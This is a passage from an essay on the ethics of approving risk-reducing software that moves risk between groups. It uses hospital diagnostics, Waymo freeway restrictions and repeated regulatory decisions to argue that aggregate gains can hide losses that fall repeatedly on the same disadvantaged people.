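Defenders of totals have a strong reply, which is that refusing a deployment also moves risk from one group to another. Suppose the hospital network can't treat its two age groups differently and turns the software down. Each year, it will miss a dangerous condition in 128 more younger patients and 40 fewer older ones than it would with the software. The younger patients did not agree to carry that extra risk for the older ones.

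Anyone who refuses on behalf of the older patients therefore has to count a missed condition in an older patient as at least 3.2 times as bad as one in a younger patient. That weight might be defensible, for instance if older patients already receive worse care throughout the hospital. But it is large, and a person who objects to risk transfer in general terms can avoid stating it.

An absolute rule against such transfers would also cause harm. If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off every road because the cars endangered crews in closed freeway lanes, about 86 more crashes would have injured pedestrians. California's order covered only freeways, so it protected the crews and kept most of the safety gain.

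Hicks also argued that if a society always accepts net gains, the people who lose from one decision will usually win from others, and in the long run almost everybody ends up better off. The hospital figures support this if chance decides who loses each time. Suppose a society faces 20 similar decisions about unrelated systems, and each one raises risk for a randomly chosen fifth of the population by 20 in 10,000 and lowers it for everyone else by 16 in 10,000. After all 20 decisions, only about 1 percent of people would face more risk than if the society had refused every time.

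If the same fifth lost every time, their risk would have risen by 400 in 10,000 while everyone else's fell by 320, and the total would be the same as before. The case for totals therefore depends on losses from different systems falling on different people, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Groups that get less medical care look healthier in cost data, and districts that police already patrol heavily look more criminal in arrest records, so software that learns from these records can repeat an existing disadvantage. A regulator who reviews one system at a time could approve all 20 without noticing that the same people kept losing, since each system would show only a modest loss to a minority and a larger total gain to everyone else.
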